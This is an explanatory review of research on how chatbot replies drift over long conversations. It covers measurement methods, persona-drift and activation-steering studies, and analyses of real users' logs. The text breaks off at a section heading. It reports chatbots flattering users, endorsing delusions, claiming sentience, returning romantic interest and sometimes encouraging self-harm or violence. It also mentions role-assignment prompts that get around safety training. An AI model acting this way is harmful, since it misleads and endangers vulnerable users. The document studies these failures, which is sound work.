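# Studying how chatbots respond across long conversations: methods, evidence and limits

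## Conversation threads and how a chatbot reads them

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer written messages. Developers first train the model to predict how a passage of text continues, then train it further to answer as an assistant. Users rarely stop at one question, and a conversation can run from a few messages to several thousand. A thread is one conversation between a user and a chatbot, with all its messages in order. An exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

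Researchers study long threads because a model's replies may change as the thread goes on. The model may agree more readily, drop cautions it gave at the start, take on a persona or lose track of what the user told it. Such a change counts as drift if someone has measured it by position in the thread and against a stated baseline. Positions are usually counted in "turns", but the word has two meanings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports conversations of 20 turns, meaning 20 user messages and 20 replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts every message as a turn in its developer reference, so the same conversation would have 40.

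In an invented thread of three exchanges, a man who has designed a card game asks a chatbot whether the game could sell, and the chatbot answers that it sounds like a hit. He asks whether to put his savings into a first print run, and the chatbot helps him plan one. He then writes that he has handed in his notice at work, and the chatbot congratulates him. Each reply fits the one before it, but someone who saw only his last message might have expected the chatbot to ask how he would pay his rent.

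### How the model produces a reply

The model that congratulates him has kept no running state since its previous reply. Each time he presses "send", software assembles one long text out of the app's hidden instructions, the whole thread so far and his new message, and the model reads all of it afresh. Everything that the model reads before it writes a reply is its context. In symbols, the reply at exchange t is

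a_t ~ p( · | s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t )

where s stands for the hidden instructions (developers call them the system prompt), each u for a message from the user and each a for a reply from the model. The letter p denotes a probability distribution over all possible replies, given everything to the right of the bar, and the sign ~ means that the actual reply is one random draw from it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" in its guide for programmers. The company can also store a conversation on its own servers to save programmers the trouble of resending it, but it still bills them for all the earlier text as input at every new reply.

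Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine p, and a conversation does not change them. The model at exchange 100 is therefore the same function as at exchange 1, applied to a longer text. Its behavior can still be very different late in a thread. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to in-context learning. Language models adapt their output to patterns in the text before them, and as relevant material accumulates, it can outweigh tendencies from training. Drift must therefore come from something in the context, unless the company swapped the model during the thread.

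The random draw happens in small steps. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A chatbot picks one token at random according to the probabilities its model assigns, adds it to the text and repeats. The sampling temperature, T, changes those probabilities. If two tokens have chances of 70% and 30% at T = 1, they have chances of about 84% and 16% at T = 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%, so many researchers set the temperature to 0 in the hope of repeatable results. In practice, the results are only partly repeatable. Working at temperature 0, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited the histories of finished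 conversations to see whether the outcome would change. For 60 conversations, they ran the edit with the largest effect twice more, and in 43 of the 60 all three runs had the same kind of effect.

### Earlier replies as input

From the second exchange onward, the model's reply depends partly on its own earlier words, so chance variation in the first reply can affect the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model calls the card game a likely hit in 30% of first replies and answers guardedly in the other 70%. It then encourages the man to invest his savings 60% of the time after the enthusiastic reply and 10% of the time after the guarded one. If he sends the same messages in either case, the chance of encouragement is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and 18 of those 25 percentage points come from threads with an enthusiastic first reply. Someone who has only one thread cannot tell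 whether the model usually encourages such plans or whether this user got an unlucky first reply.

There is good evidence that real models carry early mistakes forward, though most of it comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) compared 15 models on tasks given in one message and on the same tasks with the details spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details were spread out, and they concluded that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". The drop alone does not show that the models' earlier replies caused it, since the user's information also arrived piecemeal. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), a paper on training models to resist the problem, sorts such failures by origin and attributes "over 70%–90%" of them to previous replies.

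Li and colleagues tested the causal claim directly. They took threads in which a model had failed a task that it solved when it got all the details at once, replaced one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again and let the model rewrite everything that followed. Of 157 failed threads on pass-or-fail tasks, 76 (48.4%) succeeded after at least one of these replacements. This figure somewhat overstates the effect, because all the threads had started as failures and the researchers tried about six replacements per thread, so each had several chances to succeed by luck. When they instead replaced all the earlier replies at once, in a larger set that included successes, 303 of 595 failures became successes but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so a model's earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as errors.

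The same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write new replies at 729 points in 150 real conversations. A second language model judged that 14.3% of these replies carried over something wrong or unwanted from an earlier reply, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for a program that grouped data with one method and later asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. At the points where they had found the most common kinds of fault, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length. The judge found none of the faults in the fresh replies. Some would probably have disappeared in any second set of replies, because a judge makes mistakes and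 sampling varies, but a fall to zero is hard to explain by chance alone.

A chatbot's replies also affect what the user writes next. A man who is told that most new games lose money may never ask about his savings, so the first reply, a_1, can shape the user's next message, u_2, as well as the chatbot's next reply, a_2. Experiments that keep the user's messages fixed leave out this effect on the user's messages, which Li and colleagues list among the limits of their own experiments.

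### Context limits and memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is counted in tokens and covers the model's output as well as its input. Nicholls and colleagues give the window of the first ChatGPT as 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so the model could no longer read the earliest messages after a handful of exchanges. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a current guide for developers, lists one million tokens for the newer models and 200,000 for the others.

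Very long threads still reach the limit. The software may then drop the oldest messages, as chat apps such as claude.ai can do, or replace the early part of the thread with a summary, which developers call compaction. Either way, the user can scroll up to messages that the model no longer receives. The context can also include text that is not part of the visible reply. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the context of later replies for its newer models but removes it for older ones.

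Models also become less accurate and recall less in long contexts, a problem engineers call context rot. Popular accounts often blame it for chatbots becoming less safe in long conversations. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, for example, uses the term for conversations that drift into odd viewpoints or personalities. In context rot, the model makes too little use of the earlier conversation, whereas in the card-game thread it relies on it too much by building on its own first verdict. The two problems deserve separate names, and a remedy for one could easily worsen the other.

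Chat apps have also begun to carry material from one thread into the next. OpenAI began testing this feature, which it calls memory, in February 2024. According to the updates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations in April 2025, and free users got a lighter version that June. Claude now has memory on by default for individual users (Anthropic, *Release notes*, August 2026). Like s in the formula, this material is something the user did not type in the current thread.

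Memory makes a thread harder to study, because a copy of the messages is no longer a full record of what the model read. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for a reply, and warns that the sources shown beneath it may not include every factor that shaped it. Even with memory turned off, OpenAI keeps some safety-related context for rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, written by a separate model, that pass on warning signs from one conversation to a later one.

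### The app and the endpoint

Most people use a model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT. Researchers mostly use an API endpoint, a named address where a developer makes a model available to other people's programs. In the app, the company writes the hidden instructions, chooses the sampling settings and may add memory and filters. At an endpoint, the researcher writes the instructions, can often set the temperature, and usually sends the whole conversation history with each request. Changes to one do not necessarily affect the other. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the updates the company makes from time to time to its apps' hidden instructions do not apply to the API.

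Endpoints are easier to study than apps because a program can run thousands of conversations overnight. To test the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy and paste every message by hand. They found large differences between the app and the endpoint for one of the two models they tested.

An endpoint also lets a researcher supply a made-up conversation history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages "don’t have to come from Claude". A history written by another model or made up by a person arrives in the same format as a genuine one. Nicholls and colleagues point out that this gives the model no formal basis for telling the two apart, though the style of a clumsy forgery might still reveal it. When Huang and colleagues filled a history with random text, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for earlier replies it had not written.

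### From single questions to whole threads

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to send it one question and score the answer, which tests only a_1 in the formula. Events in 2025 suggested that this was inadequate. Kirgis and colleagues describe how scattered reports of harm from long conversations were followed that summer by many news stories about users whose delusional beliefs a chatbot had encouraged. One was Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe over weeks of conversation that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Some of the users were hospitalized, and a few died by suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, acknowledged that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages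 may give an answer that breaks its own rules. The statement carries weight because OpenAI was describing a fault in its own product, but OpenAI gave no rates and did not say how long a conversation had to be. In May 2026 it reported that safe replies in its long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, again without giving the starting rates. Outsiders need their own threads to examine how often safeguards fail and after how many exchanges.

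They get them in three ways:

- A logged thread is a conversation that a real user had and that researchers obtained afterwards, as they would if the card-game designer gave them his chat history.
- A replayed thread is a fixed history that researchers give to a model, which then writes the next reply, so that they could send the designer's first two exchanges and the news of his resignation to five models and compare the five answers.
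- A simulated user is a language model that researchers instruct to play the user in a live conversation with the tested model (the one whose replies they are studying), for instance as a hopeful inventor whose second message depends on the first reply.

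## Measuring how responses change across a thread

A chatbot that congratulates a man on leaving his job may have become more agreeable as the thread went on, or it may congratulate everyone who leaves a job. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a score for each reply and something to compare the score with. Let m(t) be the average score of replies at exchange t, over many threads or many runs of one thread, and let r(t) be a baseline for the same position. The gap between them is

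d(t) = m(t) − r(t)

and the model drifts if this gap changes as t increases. If the score records whether a reply encourages a risky plan, m(t) is the share of replies at exchange t that do so. The simplest baseline is the first reply, so that r(t) = m(1) throughout. Researchers also compare a model with the same model under no special instructions, or with a second model that reads the same thread. The same replies can drift against one baseline and stay level against another.

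### What does not count as drift

A model that encourages 60% of risky plans at both exchange 1 and exchange 50 does not drift, even if 60% is too high. A test with single questions would reveal this fault, since it does not depend on the length of the thread.

Random variation between replies can look like drift when the sample is small. Suppose a model encourages risky plans 30% of the time at every position in a thread, and a researcher has 14 threads. The share observed at any one exchange then has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If the replies vary independently, the difference between two exchanges has a standard error of about 17 points, so a rise from 30% to 45% could easily occur by chance.

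Loss of task accuracy is also different from drift in how a model responds. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), for example, measures how soon models give a first wrong answer in an adversarial conversation of up to eight turns. A model may give more wrong answers because it has lost track of the facts, with no change in how readily it flatters or warns. The correct answer also stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the right amount of warning depends on what the user has said so far, so drift can be an improvement.

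### Rates by position

The most direct approach is to plot m(t) exchange by exchange. Kirgis and colleagues did this for help referrals, which point the user to outside support. Two research assistants graded the strength of every referral in each reply from 1 to 3. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored almost the same, averaging 0.81 and 0.85 points per reply.

GPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at exchange 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose to a peak near the end of the 20 exchanges. The simulated users often became more absorbed in a false belief as the thread went on, so GPT-4o gave most of its referrals before the need was greatest. Judged only by their averages, the two models would have seemed equally good at making referrals.

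These figures are rough because there were only 14 conversations per model. The standard errors that Kirgis and colleagues report imply 95% intervals of about 0.1 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.3 to 1.4 for GPT-5, so the true averages may not be as close as they appear. The contrast in timing is large and fits the graders' notes, but the exact exchange at which either model peaked is not reliable, since each point on the two curves averages only 14 replies.

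A curve of averages can also misrepresent every thread that went into it. Imagine ten threads in which the chatbot switches abruptly from cautious to enthusiastic, the first at exchange 1, the second at exchange 2 and so on. The average rises by 10 percentage points per exchange, although no thread changed gradually. Real threads may also switch abruptly. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had calmed the user for the first five exchanges and then "suddenly after around turn 7" began to escalate. Plotting the individual threads would reveal such switches. In logs of real users, averages late in the thread can also mislead because the users who are still there may differ from those who left.

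### First-to-last differences and slopes

Many studies reduce the curve to one number by subtracting the first score from the last. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, report this difference alongside the average over the whole thread, and the two can point in opposite directions. They had three open models talk for ten exchanges with a simulated user about dilemmas that set one value against another, such as self-direction against security. The score came from the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to texts that people had labeled by value, turned the activations into a score for each value. Liscio and colleagues then subtracted one value's score from the other's to get the model's leaning, A_t. Their two summaries are

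average leaning = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T

net drift = A_T − A_1

When neither the model nor the simulated user had instructions, Qwen3-14B leaned towards self-direction on average but drifted towards security by a net 0.87 standard deviations of the probe's scores on its training texts. It still drifted towards security, by 0.70, when the simulated user argued for self-direction. When the researchers instructed a model to favor one value and the user to favor the other, the side that matched the model's original leaning usually prevailed. Instructions that seemed to work at first often lost their effect or had the opposite effect within ten exchanges. The probe is moderately accurate, scoring a text that expresses a value higher than one that does not about 83% of the time.

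A first-to-last difference leaves out the exchanges in between, so a model that becomes reckless at exchange 5 and recovers by exchange 10 scores zero. It also uses only two replies per thread, so if replies vary independently, it is about 4.5 times as noisy as an average over ten exchanges.

Fitting a straight line through all the positions makes better use of the data. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, did this over 100 exchanges, far more than most experiments. They wrote hidden instructions that told three models to be sarcastic, or to be cold and impersonal, and also ran each model without such instructions. All versions received the same 100 scripts of user messages, which gave 90,000 replies, and a judge (a language model that scores replies against a written rubric) rated each reply on 7-point scales. The baseline was the same model's uninstructed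 reply at the same point in the same script. Distances from it shrank in every case:

| Assigned persona | Model | Distance from own default, exchanges 1–33 | Distance late in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 |
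| Cold | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Two of the models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona faded in all three, but the shrinking distance between cold and uninstructed replies overstates how much warmer the cold replies became, because the uninstructed replies also became less warm. For DeepSeek-V3, the fitted distance falls by 1.15 points over the thread, while the cold replies rise by only 0.82 on the scales for empathy and human-likeness. The remaining third of a point must come from the uninstructed baseline. By the same calculation, the baseline accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the convergence across the three models.

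The design has two weaknesses that affect its measurement of drift. The software used a sliding window, which drops old messages as new ones arrive, so late replies may have been based on only part of the thread. The judge also received three human-rated examples with each reply, chosen to match the persona, the topic and the stage of the thread. It therefore scored a reply at exchange 90 against different examples from those used at exchange 10, so some of the measured change could come from the examples.

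*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem because its judges saw only the four messages they were rating and did not know which persona the model had been given. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD in conversations of 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. The judges rated the student's symptoms after every fourth message, with the first rating as the baseline, and still found that the persona drifted. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a short instruction about the specific behaviors that had slipped reduced it by 87%. These figures may not carry over to other personas, because Leins and colleagues chose two levels of ADHD that had already shown drift in earlier work.

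### Time to the first failure

For some behaviors, a single occurrence is what matters, and the natural question is how long a model lasts before it. Medical researchers ask the same question about patients, and their method, survival analysis, carries over. The hazard h(t) is the share of threads that fail at position t among those that have not failed before. The survival curve S(t) is the share that has still not failed after position t:

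h(t) = (failures at t) / (threads still without a failure just before t)

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Statisticians call threads that end without a failure "censored." These threads count in the denominator only until they end. This works if threads that end early had the same risk of failure as the rest, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but doubtful when users decide when to stop.

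Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied the method to a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two after a wait. At each of 20 steps, a model could answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned two. They varied the model's assigned age and appetite, whether it saw what others did, and whether it had to question itself before answering. They collected 84,540 runs across eight models, of which 14,025 ended early (16.6%, although the paper prints 17.6%).

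A survival curve, which shows the share of runs that have not yet failed, can fall even when a model's behavior stays the same, so a fall alone does not show drift. For example, a model with a constant 1% risk of failure at each exchange has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 exchanges. Drift appears as a change in the hazard, which is the risk of failure at each exchange among runs that have not yet failed. In the marshmallow runs, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first step, accounting for more than a third of all failures. The published totals imply an average risk below 0.7% at each later step.

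Even this drop in risk does not show that the agents became more patient. The total mixes eight models and 64 combinations of conditions, and those most inclined to eat drop out first, which leaves a more patient group behind. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression in which the hazard depends on the step as well as on the model and the conditions:

ln( h / (1 − h) ) = α_t + β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + …

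Here each x marks a condition or a model, each β is its effect, and α_t is the part that depends only on the step. A pattern in the α_t is better evidence of drift than the survival curve, though differences the x's do not capture can still distort it.

Among the reasons that the agents wrote just before eating, impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six, while fatigue's share was higher in the last six, at 19.7%. Here too, the early and late reasons come from different runs, so the figures do not show any agent's reasoning changing over time. Bogdanov and colleagues treat the reasons as text that the models produced, not as evidence of what caused the choice to eat.

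In the marshmallow task, a failure ends the run, but a conversation continues after a bad reply. Time to first failure therefore doesn't distinguish a chatbot that corrects itself in the next reply from one that repeats the fault 50 times.

### Distance from a reference model

All the measures so far require someone to choose a behavior and score it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, instead compare the probabilities that two models assign to the next token after reading the same conversation. If the tested model gives token y the probability q_t(y) at exchange t and the reference model gives it p_t(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

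D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) ln( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the tested model is about to call the card game either a "hit" or a "risk", with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the reference model gives each word 50%, the divergence is about 0.08. If it gives "hit" only 1% and "risk" 99%, the divergence is about 2.6. The divergence is large when the tested model favors a word to which the reference model assigns a very low probability.

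Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference and reminded it of the user's original goal. In their first task, models rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal tone, a word limit) while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with the rules. In the second, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline, so the drift was that of a simulated user and not of an assistant. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level in both tasks and did not keep growing. To describe this, they proposed the recurrence

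D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g_t is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η_t is bounded random noise and δ_t is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g_t pushes the divergence down when it is high and up when it is low, it settles around an equilibrium D*. To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted the change from one exchange to the next as a straight line, D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise, which gives D* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B the result was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

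They interpret a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force, but random variation alone would also produce one. If the divergence at each exchange were an independent draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted b would be about −1. Three of their six reported values are within 0.05 of −1. A fourth is −2.4, and a process that followed a line with that slope would swing more and more widely instead of settling. The data support the weaker claim that divergence did not grow steadily within these tasks, but eight exchanges are too few to predict what happens after several hundred.

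The evidence on reminders is also mixed. In the customer task, they lowered the average divergence by 6–12%, and a judge's ratings improved for all three models. But the fitted equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, contrary to the paper's statement that the equilibria consistently fell.

KL divergence shows that two models differ, but not how. A model could diverge from GPT-4.1 because it flatters more, flatters less or writes shorter sentences. A more serious problem for research on long threads is that KL divergence can miss changes that both models share. The reference model receives the same history, including the tested model's earlier replies, and may be influenced by it too. If both models become more agreeable together, the divergence stays flat.

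### Movement along the Assistant Axis

A model's activations can show whether it is still writing as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that were in character. They also averaged the activations over the model's ordinary replies. Subtracting the mean of the role averages from the ordinary average gives a direction v, which they named the Assistant Axis. Multiplying a reply's activations h by v, number by number, and adding the products gives the projection ⟨h, v⟩. A high projection means the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant.

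To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of v to their activations as they wrote. When steered away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be the person or thing they were asked to play, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a character to get around its safety training. Without steering, such prompts worked in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

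They then tried a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and the formula changes nothing. If it is below, the formula raises it to exactly τ (for v of length 1). Capping cut harmful replies to the same kind of prompt by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests, so the figure probably overstates the effect somewhat. Still, the steering and capping results together make it unlikely that the axis merely correlates with the models' behavior.

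Researchers measured drift by having other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 exchanges on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual assistant state when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

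A low projection is a warning sign, not a measure of harm. In a separate test, the projection of a model's first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next request, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for ChatGPT or Claude. None of the three models Lu and colleagues studied was a frontier model or wrote out reasoning before it answered.

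### Towards the default and away from it

Reani and colleagues found that models return to their default manner over a long thread, while Lu and colleagues found the opposite. The findings differ most for conversations about mental health. Lu's models moved away from their default assistant manner in therapy-like conversations, but in Reani's 100-exchange study, assigned personas faded faster in finance, medicine and mental health combined than in entertainment. Over the whole thread, the sarcastic persona's distance from the default shrank by 1.55 points in the three serious subjects and by 0.67 in entertainment.

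The different baselines can explain much of this. Lu and colleagues measured against a fixed direction set before the conversations began, while Reani and colleagues used the model's uninstructed reply at the same point in the same script. If an emotional conversation moved both the instructed and uninstructed versions of a model away from its usual assistant state, the distance between them could still shrink, because the instructed version would be converging on a moving default. The uninstructed replies in the cold-persona comparison do appear to have moved in this way.

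An assigned persona also starts far from the model's trained habits, with only its instructions to keep it there, while an uninstructed model starts at those habits, so any drift is away from them. Liscio and colleagues found that the side matching a model's original leaning usually wins, which suggests that training does pull a model toward its habits. But that pull is evidently not strong enough to keep a model in place whatever the user writes. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen had accepted the role of a broker of inside information and moved far from the assistant end. A run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of its attempts.

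Lu and colleagues tested none of the models that Reani and colleagues tested, and their conversations ran to at most 15 exchanges instead of 100, so differences in the models or conversation lengths may explain some of the disagreement. Neither study scored the same threads against both a fixed baseline and a matched one, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the baselines.

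## Studies of real users' conversation logs

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, contains conversations between recruited participants and a range of chatbots. These conversations average 3.4 turns, where a turn is a user's message and the replies to it. Recruited participants have little reason to keep talking for weeks, but some users do so by choice. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The longest conversation in these logs has 5,067 messages.

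### Where the logs come from

Researchers get many logs from users who donate them. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues paired 19,930 messages from users' ChatGPT histories with survey answers from 168 people to see whether the way people form attachments predicts how they use the chatbot. Donors can also tell researchers things that their messages don't show, such as their age or what happened after the conversation.

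Donated logs can be incomplete. ChatGPT's export file includes the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. A PDF usually includes neither, and Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for at least eight of their 19 users. The export file also contains branches, because a thread splits whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for a new version of a reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per thread, normally the one the user last had open. If a user requested three versions of a reply and continued from the most flattering, the analyzed thread would look more flattering than the model's usual output.

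Support groups and journalists can find people whom a general appeal would miss. The Human Line Project, an organization for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, removed identifying details from logs and passed them to Moore and colleagues. Journalists referred other users and in some cases had already confirmed the real-life events described in the logs.

Publicly shared links give researchers many more conversations but much less background on each. ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation, and the Internet Archive preserved many of these pages. The Washington Post downloaded 47,000 such conversations from June 2024 to August 2025, according to an extract on Slashdot, and found that about 10% involved emotions, role-play or social contact with the chatbot. Some users may not have known that their conversations would stay public. A link also shows only the one conversation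 that its user chose to share.

Only the developer can draw a random sample from all its conversations. It also knows which model wrote each reply and what hidden instructions the model had. Outsiders cannot check the results against the raw data, and privacy rules restrict what the developer's own researchers may read.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues collected logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project. They left out logs that were not in English, that their software could not read, or that showed no sign of delusions. The 19 users whose logs remained had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 threads. Because the researchers selected for harm and delusion, the rates they report apply to such cases, not to chatbot use in general.

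The researchers wrote a set of codes, which are labels with definitions and examples, to describe the messages. Five team members read samples from all the logs and three logs in full, then drafted candidate codes with help from a psychiatrist and standard clinical questionnaires. They labeled messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and revised the definitions where the labels differed. Over three rounds, they reduced 53 codes to 28. They favored codes that were either worrying or common in these logs, so some of the high rates partly reflect how they chose the codes.

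A judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message together with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, and a score of 9 for those about harm and a few others. On a check sample of 560 items, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The main rates are averages across users:

| Code | Whose messages | Average share of that speaker's messages |
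|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | Chatbot | 37.5% |
| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | Chatbot | 9.1% |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% |
| Expresses romantic interest | User | 5.8% |

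More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one sign of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%). All of these rates cover whole logs and are not broken down by position in the conversation, so they cannot show drift.

Averaging across users matters because the logs differ so much in size. One user's log contains 31% of all the messages, while the smallest log has only 125 messages. The share of chatbot messages that express romantic interest is 9% when averaged across users, but about 21% when all the chatbot messages are pooled, because romance was concentrated in the largest logs.

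Moore and colleagues also looked at how chatbots responded to users in crisis. Two team members read every user message that the judge had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Within three messages of a suicidal or self-harming thought, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage in the paper gives the encouragement rate for violence as 17%, which appears to be the discouragement rate.

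The figures on violence are the least reliable in the study. The team checked the users' messages, but the judge alone classified most of the replies. In the check sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten replies the judge had flagged as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had flagged as discouraging it. Only two users had five or more messages with violent thoughts, so a different pair of users could have produced very different rates.

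### Romance and the length of a thread

Messages that express romantic interest, from either side, are followed by conversations more than twice as long as messages that do not. Moore and colleagues obtained this result by fitting a regression for each code:

ln R = β_0 + β_1·x + β_2·f + error

Here R is the number of messages left in the thread, x is 1 if the current message has the code and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of the thread that has passed. The ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it is e^β_1. This ratio is above 2 for romantic interest and above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claims to be sentient.

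One plausible explanation is that a chatbot's declarations of love keep people talking. Moore and colleagues cite other research in which companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. But users who are already attached to a chatbot may invite romantic replies, and would have kept talking anyway. Both could happen in the same conversation, where the user's interest and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other.

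The regression cannot separate these explanations. A message that is a fraction f of the way through a thread of L messages has R = (1 − f)·L messages remaining, so two messages at the same f can differ in R only if their threads differ in length. Halfway through, a thread of 400 messages has 200 remaining and a thread of 20 has 10. By controlling for f, the regression in effect compares the lengths of the threads in which romantic and other messages occur. Its result would be much the same whether romance prolonged the threads or long threads gave romance time to develop.

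If users never expressed affection before message 100, and affection had no effect on when they stopped, every romantic message would still come from a thread of at least 100 messages. Half of the threads in these logs have 14 messages or fewer, so romance would predict longer conversations in the regression even though it prolonged none of them.

Differences between users could produce the same pattern, because the regression pools everyone's messages and romance was most common in the largest logs. Moore and colleagues accounted for the grouping of messages by user when they calculated the margin of error, but that adjustment does not remove the differences between a user who writes long romantic threads and one who writes short practical ones.

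A better comparison would take threads by the same user that had all reached, say, message 50, and ask whether those with a recent romantic message were less likely to end at the next message. This would control for stable differences between users and for the fact that longer threads have more chances to include a romantic message. It would not rule out that a lonely evening makes someone both more affectionate and more talkative. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations in most places, but they make a causal claim in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

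Chatbots in the study also readily returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do the same within the next three messages. This is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in probability when a behavior is already common. The paper's counts imply a baseline probability of about 52%, so multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises it to about 89%. The baseline is a rough estimate because it treats messages as independent. The high rate fits the idea that users invite these replies, but it does not rule out that the replies then keep users in the conversation.

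### Which side leads

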